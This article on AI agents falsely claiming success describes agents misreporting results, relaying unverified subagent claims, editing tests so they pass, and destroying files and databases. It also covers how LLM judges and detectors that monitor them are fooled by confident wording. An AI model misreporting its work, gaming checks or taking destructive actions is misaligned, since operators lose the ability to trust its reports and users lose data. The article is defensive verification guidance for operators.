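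Delegation creates a similar problem, because the main agent may see only a subagent's summary. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

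Evidence is clearest for misread results, because we can compare the result with the claim directly. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent filtered a code checker's output to a line ending "No fixes applied" and reported "All clean". The line meant only that the checker had changed nothing, and a later check found a formatting error. In OverclaimBench, models that approved a flawed proof sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had read the proof they expected instead of the one in the file.

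Agents also fail to look again before reporting. When agents had falsely claimed success, Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images to a fresh copy of a model. It detected the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's cases and 80.9% of Codex's, so the evidence was usually visible. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex 92.1%.

Telling the agent when a single grasp or placement had failed barely helped. It claimed success in 13 of 16 failed attempts (81.2%) with this feedback, compared with 14 of 16 (87.5%) without it. An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail the task, for example by placing each domino successfully but too far from the next.

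### When agents report their own damage

Some agents do report the damage they cause. Claude Opus 5 reset a developer's production database in July 2026, then reported that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Antipov used those words as his headline. Lemkin, by contrast, learned of his loss from a failed batch job. People who learn of a loss late may be unable to recover their data, because undo windows and snapshots expire.

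None of these studies measures how often agents volunteer that they have destroyed something. The nearest evidence is the 152 OverclaimBench reports in which agents admitted leaving files unread. In one, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. It had missed one of the three planted defects, but anyone who read the report would have known which proofs still needed checking.

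## How can an outcome be confirmed without the agent's word?

Some agents admit the damage they cause, but an operator cannot count on it. It is safer to read the result from the system that the agent changed, in four steps:

1. Before the action, write down the expected result, including what should stay the same.
2. After the action, read the system through a route that the agent does not control.
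3. Compare everything that changed with what should have changed.
4. If some effects take time to appear, look again later.

The expected result should be recorded before the agent acts, because people can find a reason for almost any result afterwards. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of 412 old bookings, but the agent deletes 390 and reports that the other 22 "did not qualify". If the approved number was recorded, somebody has to check those 22 bookings. Otherwise, there is no expected number to compare with 390.

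A separate route means the checking program has its own read-only credential and gets the system's address from the operator. If the program used the agent's connection settings and those pointed to the wrong database, it would find the change there and incorrectly report that the action had succeeded.

### Three meanings of "it worked"

When people say that a change worked, they may mean that the command returned success, that the object changed, or that the task is done. In a database migration, these can be very different things.

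Suppose a car-rental company stores the price of each of its 20,000 bookings in dollars, and its new invoicing program needs prices in cents. An agent has to add a `price_cents` column to the production database and fill it in. The operator expects 20,000 correct values in that column, no other changes to the database, and correct invoices the next morning.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
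|---|---|---|
| The command returned success | The migration tool finished without an error | It ran on the test database, or the migration was empty |
| The object changed | Production has the new column, with a value in all 20,000 rows | The values are wrong, or the migration also changed something else |
| The task is done | Every value matches its price, everything else is as before, and the invoices are correct | A problem that appears only later, such as in a quarterly report |

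Suppose the agent's script multiplies each price by 100 and drops any fraction. Computers store many decimal numbers only approximately, so 19.99 × 100 can come out as 1998.9999999999998, which the script saves as 1998. The tool reports success and every row has a value, but some invoices will be a cent too low. If the database stores the original prices exactly, a query can find the errors:

```
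SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bookings
  WHERE price_cents IS NULL
  OR price_cents <> ROUND(price * 100);
```

The answer should be 0. If it is 3,100, the task is not done.

This query cannot find unwanted changes elsewhere. To find those, the checking program can save a description of the database's structure and a checksum of each existing column before the migration. A checksum is a short code calculated from the data, and it almost always changes if the data does. After the migration, the only difference should be the new column. Customers keep making bookings on a live system, so the program may have to leave out rows that other people changed. Many databases can also log every command by user, which shows what commands were run with the agent's credential.

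The booking website may still run old code that fills in `price` but not `price_cents`. In that case the query returns 0 right after the migration, but 35 the next morning if customers have made 35 new bookings. The operator should run the query again after the first night's invoices, and keep the restore point from before the migration until that check passes.

### The Gemini CLI files

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost his files while trying Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one.

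On Windows, the move command renames a file if the destination does not exist. Each of Gupta's files therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly writes that the agent checked its work by listing the original folder, saw no files and declared that stage complete. But that folder would have been empty whether the files had moved safely or overwritten each other. Comparing the new folder's contents with a list of the original files would have revealed the loss.

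Gupta blames the loss on the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which reads the system after a command to confirm that the command took effect. Checking that the new folder existed before moving anything would have prevented it. The first move only renamed a file, so no data was lost until the second move destroyed that file. When a destructive step depends on an earlier one, the harness should therefore confirm the earlier step first instead of leaving all the checks until the end.

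Gupta then asked the agent to reverse the moves, and it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, would not want an agent in that condition to attempt a repair, because it might do more damage. If a check fails, the harness should stop the agent and report the system's actual state to a person or a fresh session.

The account comes from Gupta. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to his bug report and to what it calls a "purported record" of the session. Slashdot notes that Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment. The sequence is plausible because it follows from how the Windows command works.

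### A forged success response

An agent can also read a reply correctly and still be wrong because the reply is false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BreakingWeb, 519 tasks on seven copies of common types of website. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers altered it, for example by adding delays, decoys or errors. A person could detect every alteration and work around it.

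In one task, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return and received HTTP 200, the web status code for a successful request, but Yin and colleagues had forged the response and the shop's records had not changed. The agent declared the task finished at its fifth step without opening the order to check. On the normal site, the same agent completed the return.

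Across six agents, 504 runs contained a forged success of this kind, and 70% of them failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94%, depending on the model. The forgery did not cause all of these failures, because the agents also failed many tasks on the normal sites. The table covers all the kinds of alteration:

| Model | Passed on the normal site | Passed on the altered site | Altered runs the agent declared finished | Share of those that had failed |
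|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 99–100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 99–100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 99–100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 99–100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | About 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | About 65% | 58% |

The two Claude models declared far fewer runs finished, but they were no more reliable when they did. All six models were wrong more often than right when they declared a run finished. The researchers had deliberately made the websites difficult, so an operator should not expect these rates in everyday use. People coped better with the alterations. Their first-attempt pass rate on a subset of 140 tasks fell from 76.4% to 66.4%.

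In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues could classify, the six agents stopped while a required change was still missing. The agents ended these runs themselves, so allowing them more steps would probably not have helped. Yin and colleagues suggest having the agent reread the relevant part of the site before it finishes. An operator can also have the harness reread it, which works even if the agent does not.

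### Can a model tell from the transcript?

A company whose agents handle thousands of conversations may use another language model to judge from the transcripts which tasks succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such judges detect false success. It used 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks on which Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, and 1,879 from AppWorld, in which coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Both benchmarks determine success by checking the final state of the system, so the agent's wording does not affect the result.

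On τ²-bench, agents from eight model families succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, in which the agent claimed to have succeeded, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a sample of 200 clear cases, human labels agreed with this method 91.5% of the time. False successes made up 13% of the failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning. That reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check that it had.

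If the agent announced every real success, and the ambiguous cases are left out, the false share of success claims is

616 / (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%

If every ambiguous case was also a false claim, the share rises to about 11%. It also varies by company:

| Simulated company | Real successes | False successes | False share of failures | False share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | About 177 | 45% | 11% |
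| Shop | 3,134 | About 424 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, a second program plays the customer and can also inspect and change the state. If the agent claims to have repaired a phone's connection, the customer can check the phone and object if it still doesn't work. This may explain why false success was so rare there. But the telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and only one of the three companies had this arrangement. Advani therefore treats the 3% as a reason for further research and does not claim that the customer's access caused it.

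On AppWorld, agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they stopped. They marked 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%) as successes. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Judges and simple detectors

Advani measured the judges by their AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

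Five models judged a balanced sample of τ²-bench runs under several instructions. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. Confident wording seemed to raise their ratings. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure.

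Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained detectors on labelled runs, using little more than the frequency of words and word pairs. One detector scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. At those rates, if a company received 1,000 success claims and 70 were false, the detector would flag 100 claims, including about 50 false ones, and miss about 20 false claims among the other 900.

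At the same setting, the best judge found only 13% of the false successes, although 58% of its alarms were correct. That is higher than the detector's 50%, apparently because of the balanced sample, which had about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. If 7% of claims were false, the same error rates would make only about one alarm in ten correct.

The AppWorld results are harder to interpret because Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had already recorded as failures, and included no real successes. Detectors that looked only at the agent's sequence of requests reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would have had no reason to score one group higher than the other and would have got about 0.5, so the 0.54 is poor evidence that the judges were wrong. The 0.95 shows that the two kinds of failure look different,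 but it doesn't show whether the detectors can tell false successes from real ones, which an operator needs to do.

A detector also has to learn the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained a detector on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, it scored 0.70 at best. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but someone has to produce those labels by checking what happened. In a small test, rewriting honest failures in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in 20–25% of cases. Advani recommends using detectors to choose which runs to examine, and checking the system directly where the stakes are high.

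### Commit or undo

A check is most useful if a bad result automatically reverses the change. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems this way. STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions. It saves a checkpoint before each one, then records the agents' actions in order. Next, it calculates a single number for how severe the cloud system's problems are. Depending on that number, it either commits the transaction or has an "Undo Agent" reverse the recorded actions.

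The rule behind this is "transactional non-regression", which means that no transaction should leave the system worse than it was. Suppose severity is the number of failing health checks, and five are failing at the start:

| Transaction | Failing checks before | Failing checks after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed service | 5 | 2 | Commit |
| Change a network setting | 2 | 9 | Undo, which returns to 2 |
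| Correct a wrong password | 2 | 0 | Commit |

The network mistake delays the repair, but the repair can continue from where it was. The agents do not decide whether their own change helped, so a confident but mistaken explanation does not affect that decision.

The rule protects only what the severity measure covers. If a queue of 600 unprocessed orders is blocking a service, an agent could delete the queue. Every health check would then pass, and a system that counted only those checks would commit the change and lose the orders. A single number can also hide damage when something else improves, for example when ten services recover but one backup disappears. A fault that appears only overnight comes too late to stop the commit. An operator can reduce these risks by adding separate conditions that no improvement can outweigh, for example that the number of stored orders must not fall.

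Undoing can also fail, and Kang and colleagues point out that people can inspect the undo path only after the actions have run. STRATUS therefore complements checks made before the action rather than replacing them. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, counts the non-regression rule as a form of rollback. It adds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so little evidence shows how well they work on live systems.

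### How checks fail

A check may read out-of-date data. Many databases send reads to replicas, which are copies that follow the main database with a short delay. If an agent deletes the wrong customers and the check queries a replica that is 30 seconds behind, the customers still seem to be there. The check should read the main database or wait until the replica has caught up. Web pages can also show old data when a browser or server uses a saved copy, as happened with some of the altered sites in BreakingWeb.

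Software tests are a common way to confirm programming work, but a coding agent can often edit them. Suppose a test expects a refund of $50 and the agent's new code produces $45. The agent may conclude that the test is outdated and change the expected amount to $45. All the tests then pass. To prevent this, the operator can run the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot change. If the task requires new behaviour, a person should review the changed tests separately.

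A checker that shares the agent's assumption will usually reach the same conclusion. Gemini CLI took an empty source folder as proof that a move had succeeded, and a second model reading the same listing could easily have done the same. Using a different company's model does not solve this if both models read the same misleading evidence. The check has to be able to show when the assumption is false, as listing the destination folder would have done.

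The check is even less reliable if the checker sees only the agent's summary. Suppose an agent writes "all 400 customers received a refund" without knowing that 12 of the payments failed. The checker can test whether the summary is consistent but cannot discover the failed payments from it. The payment company's records would show them.

Many checks test only for the wanted change. BreakingWeb also tests that the rest of the site is unchanged. In one task, the agent has to mark five unread invoice emails as read, and it fails if it also marks an unrelated email. In 18% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for the six agents in the table, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. A check for only the required changes would have passed these runs. In a cleanup task, such a check would pass an agent that deleted the current files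 along with the old ones.

As with checks before an action, the operator should test these checks on a known failure. In the migration example, the operator could make a copy of the database, set one price wrongly in it, and delete a row from another table.

### A direct query or a second model?

A direct query is better when the expected result is a fact that some system records. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, and confident wording cannot influence it. A second model is useful when someone has to interpret the result:

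| Question | Better check |
|---|---|
| Did the customer receive the $686 refund? | Query the payment company's records |
| Do all 20,000 bookings have the right price in cents? | Query the database |
| Does the letter answer the customer's complaint? | Second model, or a person if the letter matters |
| Did the agent delete only pages about discontinued products? | Query for the list of deleted pages, then have a model or person read them |

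The last question needs both a program and a model, because a query can list every deleted page but cannot always determine what a page was about. The model should receive the original request and the program's list, but not the agent's account of what it deleted.

Advani's results are a reason for caution about models that read a whole transcript and give a single verdict, but they don't rule out second models in general, because the judges were older models and could not query the system. FaithDetector, the work-report checker, caught most unfaithful claims, though on a different task and with a newer model. But it can only use what the agent's tools returned. If a website forges a success response, the transcript supports the agent's claim, and only checking the order again would reveal the problem.

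A second model can also help write the queries. Before the migration, it could suggest that negative prices need a test, or that another program reads the same table. The operator can review those suggestions once and reuse the queries for every similar migration. If the model suggests a bad query, someone can find the mistake before the agent changes anything.
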